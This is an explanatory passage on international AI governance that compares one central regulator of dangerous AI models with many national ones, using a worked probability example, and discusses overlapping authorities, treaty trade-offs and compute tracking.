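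Suppose ten developers each have a dangerous model. If each developer has its own regulator, and each regulator independently has a 20% chance of wrongly approving the model, the chance that at least one model gets out is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Now suppose one regulator covers all ten. It has a 20% chance of being captured or relying on a faulty test, in which case it approves every model, and otherwise it blocks them all. On average two of the ten models get out under either system, but the chance that any do is only 20% with the single regulator. The chance is lower because the single regulator makes all its mistakes together. If it made independent mistakes on each model, the chance would again be about 89%.

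A central body could also set one standard before anyone gained from lowering it. It would not have to learn from a series of accidents in different places. Learning this way is one of the usual advantages of having many authorities, but it is a terrible way to learn about catastrophes.

One objection to a central regulator is that nobody can correct its mistakes. In the example, if it fails, all ten models are released. A second regulator that also covers all ten developers, fails independently and can block any release would cut the chance of this from 20% to 4%. This supports overlapping authorities, but not a system in which each country checks only its own companies. However, two regulators would block more safe models than one. A body with the power to stop any AI developer in the world could also abuse that power, and people could not escape it by moving to another country.

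A bigger obstacle is getting countries to agree to create such a body. Cihon and colleagues describe a trade-off between getting many countries to join and getting them to accept strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement weakened its legal duties so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and the United States later left anyway. An AI system that poses a catastrophic risk might be released because the rules are weak, or because one capable country refuses to accept strict ones. In a qualitative comparison with successful arms control agreements, Dasdan judges that conditions for AI are less favorable on most of eight dimensions.

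A central body with a narrower task might be easier to agree on. Cihon and colleagues mention limiting it to the most dangerous uses of AI or to governing large amounts of computing power. Because a few companies make the most advanced chips, an agreement to track those chips could start with a few governments and leave medical software and job applications to other bodies. The central body could measure computing power, but tracking it would gradually cover less of the danger as training became cheaper. If the body also had to decide which models were too dangerous to release, it would need tests that no central or local regulator has yet.
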